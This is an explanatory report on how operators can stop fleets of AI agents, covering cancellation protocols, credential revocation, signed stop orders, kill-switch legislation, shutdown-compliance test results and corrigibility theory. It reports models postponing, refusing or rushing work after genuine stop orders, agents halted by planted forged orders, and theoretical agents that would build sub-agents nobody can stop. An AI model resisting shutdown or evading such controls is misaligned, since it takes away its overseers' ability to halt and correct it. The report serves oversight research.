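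Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for handing work from one agent to another, often at a different company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque. The caller can see only a description of the agent, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, not the agent's tools, memory or plans.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiver of a cancellation request will attempt to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed". The task may already have ended, or the receiver may not support cancellation at that stage. A2A gives the caller a more useful response than MCP's basic cancellation because it returns either the task's updated state or an error. An error doesn't show whether a purchase, for example, succeeded or failed, so the caller still has to look up the task's final state. The caller can also list the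 tasks it has permission to see and filter them by state, which would help an operator that had lost its own records.

Implementations differ in what they report to the caller. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its A2A cancellation call, a successful call returns the task, and the caller should expect no more updates about it if the agent supports cancellation. An end to updates is poor evidence by itself that the work has ended. Anduril's *CancelTask* describes cancellation in the defence company's own task system, which immediately cancels a task that it has not yet sent out. Otherwise, the system passes the request to whatever is doing the work, which Anduril calls the agent. The agent must report either that the task has ended or why it cannot be cancelled.

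It makes sense to let a receiver decline, because a supplier can't cancel a delivery that has already arrived, whatever a standard requires. The greater limitation for the head of purchasing is that each of these messages names only one request or task. She would need thousands of them to cover a fleet, along with an identifier for each.

### Agents that other agents started

Suppose a purchasing agent hands its deliveries to a sub-agent at a freight company, and the sub-agent books lorries through a third agent elsewhere. If the head of purchasing ends the first agent's process, the other two still have their own inference, host machines and credentials. She can ask the freight company's sub-agent to cancel its task, but whether it cancels the lorries depends on how its developers wrote it. As Ghumare points out, A2A does not describe what a receiving agent calls in turn, so the head of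 purchasing may not know that the third agent exists.

Different people, each able to see only part of the chain, may therefore have to stop the agents one by one. It helps if each agent has its own identity. Shipley, a CrowdStrike executive, told SiliconANGLE that the company's identity service could give every agent in a swarm like July's a unique identifier. The service grants access only for the length of a task, and an agent never gets more privileges than the person who started it. Shipley also said the system wasn't foolproof. An administrator can use the identifier to single out a sub-agent, but someone still has to notice that it is running.

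Credentials can remain valid after the agent that passed them on is cut off. In the GDP Labs product, an agent that an administrator has suspended or revoked can no longer delegate, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire, so agents that already hold them can keep working.

In the earlier example, the head of purchasing revoked an agent's token at 10:05. If that agent had obtained a separate 60-minute token for a sub-agent at 10:04, a service that checks only expiry would accept the sub-agent until 11:04, four minutes longer than it would accept the original agent. If the sub-agent could renew its token, its access could continue past 11:04. An issuer can prevent both problems by refusing renewals and never letting a derived token outlast the original.

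One revocation can end the whole chain only if the issuer recorded in advance which credential came from which, and services check that record as well as the expiry time. The freight company's systems would then refuse the sub-agent's token from 10:05, although nobody had revoked that token individually.

Linking credentials could greatly reduce the number of revocations needed. If each of 4,000 purchasing agents had started five sub-agents, stopping the sub-agents separately would require a complete list of them and 20,000 further revocations. With linked credentials, the company would only need to revoke the original 4,000, or make a single revocation if all their permissions came from one authority.

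Such a system depends on other organisations taking part. If the freight company had issued its sub-agent's login independently, the login would not derive from the purchasing company's authority, so the revocation would not affect it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering AI systems and tying them to identified people or companies, and it lists participants outside the framework among the scheme's limits. It also leaves empirical validation and a formal threat model open, so the scheme's reliability during a real shutdown is unknown.

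Revoking all access at once can also go too far. A sub-agent that has booked a lorry, for example, would lose the login it needs to release the lorry.

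## How can an agent tell a genuine stop order from a forged one?

An agent that receives a stop order while it still has its logins can tidy up before it stops, for example by releasing a lorry it has booked and noting which orders it has sent. But that works only if the agent, or the software around it, accepts the order as genuine.

### Two errors

An agent can ignore a genuine stop order, which lets the faulty buying continue, or obey a forged one, which lets a competitor halt the shops' purchasing with a message. Each error has an easy fix that makes the other more likely. Software that halts whenever a message contains the word "stop" will never ignore a stop order from the head of purchasing, but it will also halt when a supplier writes "please stop using the old order form". Software that accepts no orders can't be fooled by a forged one, but the head of purchasing can't order it to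 stop.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models with genuine shutdown requests that carried no proof of origin. It also tested them with requests planted in files and query results that the agents read as part of their work, where stopping was the wrong response. The models that most reliably obeyed the genuine requests were also the easiest to halt with planted ones. The paper concludes that without a way to check the source, "agents trade one failure for the other".

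Obeying a forged order can sometimes be a good outcome, as when police shut down malware by sending it commands that it accepted as its owners'. For a legitimate operator, though, it is harmful if an agent obeys a forged stop order or ignores a genuine one.

### The soldier who did not believe the leaflets

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, ignored a genuine order for more than 28 years. The army sent him to the Philippine island of Lubang late in the Second World War with orders never to surrender, according to Langbart's 2023 post for the US National Archives, *Onoda of the Jungle*. Towards the end of 1945, aircraft dropped leaflets printed with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita. According to the website Rare Historical Photos, Onoda's group studied the leaflet closely and decided it was a fake. They had dismissed an earlier leaflet as Allied propaganda, partly because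 people were still shooting at them.

In February 1974 a Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda in the jungle. The government then traced Onoda's former commander, Taniguchi, and flew him to Lubang, according to The Independent's obituary. On 9 March Taniguchi told Onoda in person that Japan had lost and relieved him of duty, and Onoda surrendered.

Onoda's doubts were reasonable, since anyone with a printing press could put Yamashita's name on a leaflet, and his orders never to surrender gave him a reason to distrust any message telling him to. He accepted the news from a man he could recognise. Before then, Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* reports, he and his comrades killed several people on Lubang and wounded dozens. Truthdig's *The WWII Soldier Who Refused to Believe the War Was Over* puts the number killed at 30. Sending someone he recognised worked for one soldier, but nobody can do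 the same for 4,000 purchasing agents in an afternoon.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets software check an order without recognizing the person who sent it, provided the company stored its public key in the agents' software before they started work.

If the signature passes the software's test, it shows which key signed the order and that nobody has changed the text since. Changing "pause the fruit buyers" to "pause all buyers", for example, would make the test fail.

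The signature on a stop order from March is still valid in June, so software that checks only the signature would accept the same order if someone sent it again. To prevent this, the signed text has to include something that ties it to one occasion, such as an expiry time or a number that the software will accept only once.

Biyani and colleagues built a signature check into their main tests. The agent's instructions identified the trusted operator by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the operator's key. On receiving a shutdown request, the agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check. A separate program then tested the signature and reported the result to the agent, which still had to choose what to do. Some agents kept working after learning that a request was genuine. Authentication can establish whether an agent should believe an order, but it doesn't ensure that the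 agent obeys unless the surrounding software checks the signature and ends the agent's loop itself.

The check was also optional, and an agent that skips an optional check gets no protection from it.

### What a signature leaves open

A thief who copies the head of purchasing's secret key can produce signatures identical to hers. The software cannot detect the forgery, so the company has to discover the theft and replace the key.

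A signature also doesn't prove that the signer has the authority to stop an agent, so somebody has to decide beforehand whose key may stop which agents. Nobody has yet decided this for shutdowns that governments order. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would order one.

Even an order from the right person can be unlawful or mistaken. To order a nuclear strike, the US president responds to letters read out by a duty officer with a reply from a laminated card. If the codes match, the military takes this as proof that the order comes from the president or a successor, according to War on the Rocks. The codes cannot show that the president has good reason to give it. Von Hippel (2024) drew this distinction in *The Author Responds*, part of a debate about land-based missiles. His opponent had described protections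 against unauthorised launches, but von Hippel was worried about an "authorized but mistaken" launch, ordered in under ten minutes because of a false alarm.

In June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order by letter. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order but never questioned who sent it, so even a perfect signature would not have resolved the dispute.

### Requiring several key holders

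A company that fears a stolen key can divide the power to sign among several people, but it then risks locking itself out. The International Association for Cryptologic Research locked itself out of the results of its online election in 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key material and had to act together to decrypt the result, but one of them permanently lost his key. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement that it would hold the vote again, this time with any two of the three able to decrypt. The original rule was meant to prevent two trustees from colluding, and heise's *Key gone* observes that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than losing access themselves.

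The same arithmetic applies to signing a stop order. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any given key, and each key holder has a 90 per cent chance of responding within ten minutes.

| Who must sign | Chance that a thief can forge the order | Chance of a genuine order within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A single key holder | 1% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 97.2% |
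| All three | 0.0001% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three key holders looks better than relying on one person, both against theft and against absence. But these figures apply only if thefts and absences are independent, which they won't be if all three people keep their keys in the same safe or board the same flight.

The table also doesn't show the delay within those ten minutes. If the three key holders respond after 2, 9 and 40 minutes, a stop order goes out after 2 minutes if it needs one signature, 9 if it needs two, and 40 if it needs all three. If each of the purchasing fleet's 4,000 agents makes one purchase every five minutes, the fleet makes about 800 purchases a minute. Waiting for the second signature would allow 5,600 more purchases, and waiting for the third would allow another 24,800.

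Nuclear forces accept such delays, but they apply them to launching. Minuteman missile crews had to turn two keys at the same moment in locks 12 feet apart, and another launch centre or an airborne command post had to concur, according to American Military University. In a letter published by the Arms Control Association, Matthew Costlow noted that the US Air Force's rules for nuclear software make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. The equivalent for a fleet of agents would be a quick stop and a slow restart. That suits the purchasing agents, but it is less clearly right for agents whose sudden absence would endanger people.

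### Bombers that turned back in silence

In the late 1950s, US bomber crews needed no order to turn back. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from 1958, describes a procedure called "Fail Safe". If radar seemed to show an attack, the bombers on alert would take off at once. Commanders had briefed the crews to return from a set point on the route unless they received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that this point varied with every mission.

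Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, called the system "Positive Control". It used the same principle from September to December 1958, when it kept nuclear-armed B-52s from a base in Maine in the air around the clock. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, crews received frequent routine messages that needed no answer. They stayed on their holding routes unless they received a different kind of message committing them to combat.

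Under this arrangement, a bomber with a broken radio turned back. An enemy who wanted to start a war by deception had to forge the order to continue, so crews most needed to authenticate that order. Preventing an attack required no forgery if the enemy could block the "go" word. In the Air Force's tests, 95 per cent of the aircraft received the word. At that rate, one crew in twenty would have turned back during a real war, but the chief of staff expected better communications to bring reception close to 100 per cent.

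A lease on an agent's permission uses the same principle, because the agent stops when no renewal arrives. Leases suit work that an agent can safely drop. The bombers had a base to return to and enough fuel to reach it, but a purchasing agent that lost its connection halfway through an order would leave the supplier waiting.

### Destroying a missile after launch

The 1958 memorandum also noted that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be turned back after a false alarm. Engineers fitted explosives to missiles on test flights so that a safety officer could destroy one that strayed off course. But operational missiles carried no such device when *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed one. Frankel pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render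 harmless a weapon launched by accident. His system would detect a launch, establish whether anyone had authorised it, and if necessary relay a destruct code to the missile by satellite.

The military objected that an enemy might send the code. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, who warned of a "fail-disable potential" that people with inside knowledge could exploit. It also quotes Eric Schlosser, who writes in his history *Command and Control* that Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to detonate them all in flight.

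Frankel tried to answer the objection by calculating how hard the destruct code would be to guess. The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros matching a string inside the missile, giving about 4.3 billion possibilities. Even if the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have roughly a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing correctly. Intercepting one code would not help an enemy guess the next, because the codes would be unrelated random numbers.

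Theft of the codes was harder to rule out. Frankel suggested changing them regularly and storing them at separate sites, so that a spy at one missile field could affect only a small part of the arsenal. He also proposed splitting each code into pieces and requiring a certain number of them to reconstruct it. He admitted that none of this could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk".

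So Frankel added a "disable code", which would permanently turn off a missile's destruct mechanism once leaders had made an irreversible decision to attack. He made an exception for missiles launched on warning alone, since the warning might prove false. The disable code protects the missile from a forged stop order only by making a genuine one impossible, and it creates another secret to guard. Retired submarine commanders disliked the whole idea because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable.

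Frankel concluded that national security gave no scientific, cryptographic or logical grounds for rejecting his system. That seems too strong, because his calculation deals with guessing, while the generals worried about inside knowledge. Their objection has less force against a stand-down of AI agents, at least where a pause does little harm. An operator that discovers a false stop order can restart its agents, whereas a country can't recover a destroyed missile.

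### Would a mandatory kill switch be a target?

Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act have revived General Power's objection. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a failed scheme that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. According to the piece, researchers found a serious flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit the government's access. The piece argues that compulsory kill switches would likewise put a deliberate weakness into systems that banks, power grids and water companies increasingly depend on.

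The comparison with the Clipper Chip is loose. The piece acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, so it is better evidence that a compulsory control may fail than that a stranger will take it over.

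*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner essay by writers with legal and technical backgrounds, imagines a rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. The essay argues that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. It favors a regulatory focus on testing, secure design and resilience instead.

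One reply is that attackers can already try to misuse a provider's shutdown controls, whether or not Congress passes the bill. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in June without any kill-switch law, and OpenAI told Axios that it aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The bill also gives the government less direct control than the word "backdoor" implies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would send an order to the company, which would carry it out. The text does not give officials a key or a connection to the models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) criticizes the scheme because it would still rely on private companies to cooperate. A forger would therefore have to deceive the company's staff or break into its systems.

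Under the bill, an order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and it could be as narrow as suspending one account. The company would have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would have to verify this and report to Congress. If the order was forged, the company would be confirming an order the Secretary had never issued. That would probably expose the forgery quickly, but only after the shutdown.

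The introduced text has no provision on how a company should check that an order really came from the Secretary. It allows fines of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions but sets no penalty for obeying a fake order, so a company's lawyers might well advise it to shut down first and verify the order afterwards. The department could address this in the detailed rules, for example by specifying how it will authenticate its orders.

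A false order to a provider would also affect far more people than a false order to one fleet. If someone deceived the provider that hosts the purchasing agents' model, those agents would stop getting answers, and so would the agents of every other customer using that model. The purchasing company's signature check would never run, because no order would reach the company's software.

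## Do current models obey a stop order?

Current models obey most stop orders, but none of the seven that Biyani and colleagues tested obeyed every one. Their method, ShutdownMod, covers the moment after an order arrives, when the agent can check the signature and must decide what to do. Unlike a control that ends the agent's process, a stop order works only if the agent decides to obey it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs".

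### How the test works

The ShutdownMod software takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it short, inserts a stop request as the next thing the agent reads, and has a model respond. Biyani and colleagues used 50 recordings each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with a coding agent).

One of the six requests told the agent to stop now, without giving a reason. The other five cited an order from a human overseer, an emergency elsewhere in the company, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, and a usage budget that was 95 per cent spent. Each request arrived at ten different points in each recording. With seven models, that makes 63,000 tests.

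Biyani and colleagues counted a model as complying if it chose to stop, whether or not it had checked the signature first. They counted it as not complying if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or issued more commands for its task. Empty or garbled replies were counted separately, as no decision. The table gives the rates of non-compliance.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
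|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

A model that reliably obeys stop orders in one kind of work may not do so in another. Qwen almost always stopped when told to during software repairs but kept working in more than one in ten of the command-line tests. Part of that gap may come from the tests, since the three sets used different interfaces and scoring rules.

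On Terminal-Bench, a further 6.0 per cent of responses contained no decision, so only 90.3 per cent were stops. An agent that sends an empty reply does no harm at that moment, but its operator can't count it as stopped.

Compliance varies more among models outside the main group. In a side test, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models a plain request to stop, with no signature to check, once during each of 50 software repairs. Fifteen models failed to comply in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. The small Qwen 3.5 9B failed in 78 per cent and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 44 per cent, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 always complied.

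### Why some agents carried on

On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine, compared with 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat figure overstates the problem, because agents had confirmed the signature in 73.6 per cent of all tests in that set. The implied rate of non-compliance on SWE-chat was about 1.1 per cent after a successful check and 2.0 per cent otherwise. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 0.9 and 6.0 per cent. The agents chose whether to check, so the figures don't prove that checking made them more obedient.

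Some agents that failed to stop seem to have meant to. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that Biyani and colleagues could classify, the agent accepted the order and asked for no delay, but selected "postpone" instead of "stop". The plain request to stop had the highest failure rate on SWE-chat, and these mix-ups made up almost half of its failures. The mix-ups still matter when an operator's software acts on the selected option.

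A separate AI model sorted the reasons that agents gave. In 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent described the request as suspicious. Most of those responses came from Qwen, which rarely used the signature check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. In another 22.0 per cent, the agent put the task first. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in more than half of non-compliant responses and argued that the work was nearly finished in 14.4 per cent. In one case, Kimi confirmed the signature on a scheduled shutdown and then postponed the shutdown because it had completed its repair but not yet submitted it.

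Kimi also treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, even though the warning included an explicit instruction to stop. It wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". If the work itself is harmful, an agent that responds to a stop order by rushing to finish could do more damage than one that ignores the order.

In all three sets, agents complied most often with requests that cancelled the task. On Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate was 1.1 per cent for these requests, compared with 6.4 per cent for scheduled shutdowns. A plausible explanation is that a cancelled task leaves the agent nothing to finish. The head of purchasing might therefore do better to tell her agents that the company has cancelled their orders than to announce a shutdown. But the evidence for this is thin, because the six requests differed in several ways at once.

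### Genuine orders and planted ones

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmark sets without a trusted operator or any signature to check. They report higher non-compliance for most models, but counted missing decisions as failures only in these runs. To correct for that, the first two columns of figures below count everything except a stop as a failure, both with and without the check. The last column covers the planted requests, where stopping was the error.

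| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

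Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol treated most stop requests as genuine, so they missed few genuine orders but acted on many planted ones. Qwen and Fable 5 almost never acted on a planted request, but they also failed to act on many genuine ones. A purchasing fleet running on Gemini would respond well to its operator, but a stranger could halt it fairly easily. DeepSeek partly avoided this trade-off, with low rates of both errors.

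Six of the seven models missed fewer orders when the check was used. DeepSeek did much worse with it, because a fifth of its replies contained no decision. The check required an exact reply format, which may have caused the missing decisions.

Biyani and colleagues tested a signature check against only one of the two errors. They planted no requests in the runs with a check, so nobody knows how many of Gemini's 26 mistakes the check would have prevented.

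There were also only 32 planted requests. A model that wrongly stopped 9 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 32 attempts, so Qwen's perfect score may be partly luck. Twenty of the requests were in code files and only two in database results. All 32 used the wording of the overseer's order, which the models complied with most often when it was genuine, so other wordings might have fooled them less often.

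### What replayed histories leave out

No agent in these tests was in the middle of a live job. The models read a history, and the test software blocked any command they tried to run. A "stop" was only a recorded answer, so it doesn't show that a running agent would have ended its work and stayed stopped. All the tasks came from software development, so the results may not carry over to agents that do other work, such as buying goods.

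Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to rate transcripts on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (evaluation). The Terminal-Bench transcripts averaged 0.975 and the SWE-chat transcripts 0.788, close to the 0.807 that the same judges gave to a collection of genuine transcripts. SWE-chat therefore looked more realistic to the judges, but it is unknown what the tested models themselves noticed.

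ShutdownMod also begins only when the request arrives, so it would count an agent that talked its operator out of sending one as fully compliant. *The Law of Stop* finds that testers can provoke active resistance in models from several companies, while Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites follow-up work in which clearer instructions eliminated it. Biyani and colleagues list an experiment by Potter and others on "peer-preservation", or models protecting other models, among recent studies of oversight failures. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) used their KILLBENCH tests to study hostile agents. They found that content an agent reads can sometimes halt it, but success depends heavily on the model, and every method they tried also disrupted harmless agents.

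### From one agent to ten thousand

The average rate of non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 3.6 per cent. If an operator sent a stop order to 10,000 agents and each had that chance of not complying, about 360 would carry on. If the agents' responses were independent, the number would nearly always fall between 320 and 400, and the chance that all 10,000 stopped would be practically zero.

It is doubtful that the agents would respond independently, though, because a fleet may well run on a single model and receive a single message. If one agent finds the wording suspicious, thousands of copies may too. In the extreme case, every copy would respond alike, and the operator would have a 96.4 per cent chance of stopping the whole fleet and a 3.6 per cent chance of stopping none of it. The average number of agents left running would still be 360, although no single order would leave that number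 running.

The test results fall between these extremes, and they cluster by model and by wording. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5 per cent of the emergency requests but only 2.3 per cent of the cancellations. Fable 5 never failed to comply with either. At Qwen's rates, about 2,750 agents in a fleet of 10,000 would keep running after an emergency request, and about 230 after a cancellation. An operator who planned for 360 agents to keep running could be wrong by a factor of seven.

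A fleet that mixed several models would be less likely to disobey all at once, but more likely to contain at least one model that reacts badly to a given message.

### Corrigibility

The tests measure what agents do but don't explain why an agent with a goal would let anyone turn it off. In the theory of rational agents, a utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent usually scores higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to want to survive.

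Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite that incentive. They set five demands for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to cause the press.
4. It creates sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
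5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third demands are in tension. Suppose a purchasing agent scores 10 points for finishing the week's orders and 4 for shutting down on request. It gains 6 points by preventing the request. If the company raises the shutdown reward to 15, the agent instead gains 5 points by provoking a request, perhaps by ordering something outrageous.

Soares and colleagues examine a way to balance the two, based on a technique called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the score for shutting down:

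correction = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

In the example the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 points either way and won't give up any points to influence the button. But the same correction keeps the agent from meeting the fourth demand. Suppose the agent is building a sub-agent to chase deliveries, and making it obey stop orders would take 0.01 points of effort. Without that step, the sub-agent would keep running after a shutdown, and the shutdown score might drop from 4 to −96. The correction would then grow from 6 to 106 and make up the whole loss. The agent expects 10 points with a sub-agent that nobody can stop and 9.99 with an obedient one, so it builds the first.

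Soares and colleagues mention that the original version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes agents act as if they held false beliefs. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five demands. A fleet depends most on the fourth demand, because an agent that stops but leaves disobedient sub-agents running has made the operator's problem worse.

### The off-switch game

A different approach gives the agent a reason to let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

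A purchasing agent might be deciding whether to order 600 crates of oranges. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the company would gain 10 points from the order and a 30 per cent chance that it would lose 10.

- If it orders at once, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points.
- If it turns itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits, and the head of purchasing always judges correctly, she allows the good order and blocks the bad one. The agent expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

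Waiting is worth 3 points more than acting, so the agent has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

The argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the head of purchasing misjudges 20 per cent of orders, waiting is worth 5 points, still more than acting without her approval. At 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 3 points, and the agent does better to bypass her. An agent certain that the order is good gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge and loses by waiting for a fallible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

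Later work has kept the central condition. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) concludes that an agent will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, arguing that the original's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

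Uncertainty does not make an agent accept being stopped if it is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that its designers told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and be willing to learn which, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Indifference to when shutdown comes

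In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent can prefer one two-hour run to another, but never a two-hour run to a one-hour run or the reverse. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. Given a choice between runs of different lengths, the agent picks at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely. Resisting nearly always takes some time or computing power, so the agent doesn't resist.

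The main difficulty is recklessness. Thornley describes an agent that earns money for its user and can work or steal. Working earns $1 and leaves a 99 per cent chance of surviving to earn another $100. Stealing earns $2, but people will probably catch the agent and shut it down, which leaves only a 1 per cent chance of earning the $100. The user can expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. The agent steals because theft pays a dollar more for a run of any given length, and the agent ignores how its choice affects the length. Thornley replies that such an agent at least lets people shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

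Sub-agents are also a concern. Thornley argues that an agent that needs help will probably copy itself, and that the copies will be equally indifferent to shutdown. This argument applies to a purchasing agent that starts more purchasing agents, but not to one that passes a job to a freight company's agent, which may run on another model with different training.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the training on small agents that collect coins in a grid and on a language model that chose among written options in a similar game. The training lowers an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. On new examples, the language model scored the maximum for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality, where 1 meant an even split between long and short runs. These are toy problems, and the usefulness score counts only how well the agent did for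 the length of run it chose. Thorstad objects that this hides what the agent loses by being neutral. A neutral agent would still choose the shorter run half the time even if the longer one would collect a thousand times as many coins.

Thorstad also doubts that the theory proves as much as people think. Thornley's earlier theorem on why agents resist shutdown describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes would take the request into account. The high compliance in ShutdownMod fits this view, though those agents had little to lose by stopping.

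Nayebi proposes another design, which Lee and colleagues group with those whose proofs hold over a finite horizon, meaning a limited number of steps. It ranks safety above task success and scores the two separately, so no amount of success at the task could make up for ignoring a stop order. The main difficulty is verification, because no general procedure can determine in every case whether a hacked agent will still accept correction, although an auditor can check a limited number of steps.

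## Can an operator be sure that every agent has stopped?

Some agents may keep running even if none refuses a stop order. Suppose the head of purchasing sends a stop order to the 4,000 agents on the company's list, and every agent that receives it obeys. Some agents could still keep running for any of these reasons.

| Cause | Example | What the head of purchasing sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable host | A warehouse computer loses its link to head office but can still reach suppliers | No reply from the agent on that computer |
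| Queued or scheduled work | A timer starts a new agent at six every morning | A reply from the old agent, confirming that it stopped |
| Forgotten sub-agent | A sub-agent keeps booking lorries after its parent stops | A reply from the parent only |
| Unregistered copy | An engineer copied an agent in the spring to test it and left it running | Nothing, because the copy isn't on her list |

If 3,940 agents reply and 60 don't, she knows which 60 to look for. The other causes don't show up in her records. All 4,000 agents on the list could confirm that they had stopped while 25 unregistered copies kept ordering oranges. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when it found a checkpoint still in use six days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down.

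An agent can also leave ordinary software running after it stops. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an agent could write a program that deals with other parties. For example, a short program that reorders fruit whenever stock runs low doesn't use an AI model, so refusing inference to the agent would not stop it.

### Why an inventory comes first

An operator can't tell which agents are unaccounted for without a list of those that were running. Vermeer told Hall that existing security tools could isolate an AI system as long as defenders know where it is running. Defenders often don't know where it is running, and sometimes they don't know whom to ask.

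*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information, such as who deployed the instance, its past incidents and any instances it has created. Manufacturers already use serial numbers to recall consumer products. If a freight sub-agent's ID named the purchasing agent that started it, an investigator who found the sub-agent could trace it back to the purchasing company.

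Existing identifiers are a poor substitute for agent IDs. A login token works with one service and doesn't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Several users may share an internet address. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares an agent ID to the number that an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator monitor and restrict that program alone. It also notes that one chip can process requests from several instances together, so a company can't tell how many agents it is running from the number of machines it uses.

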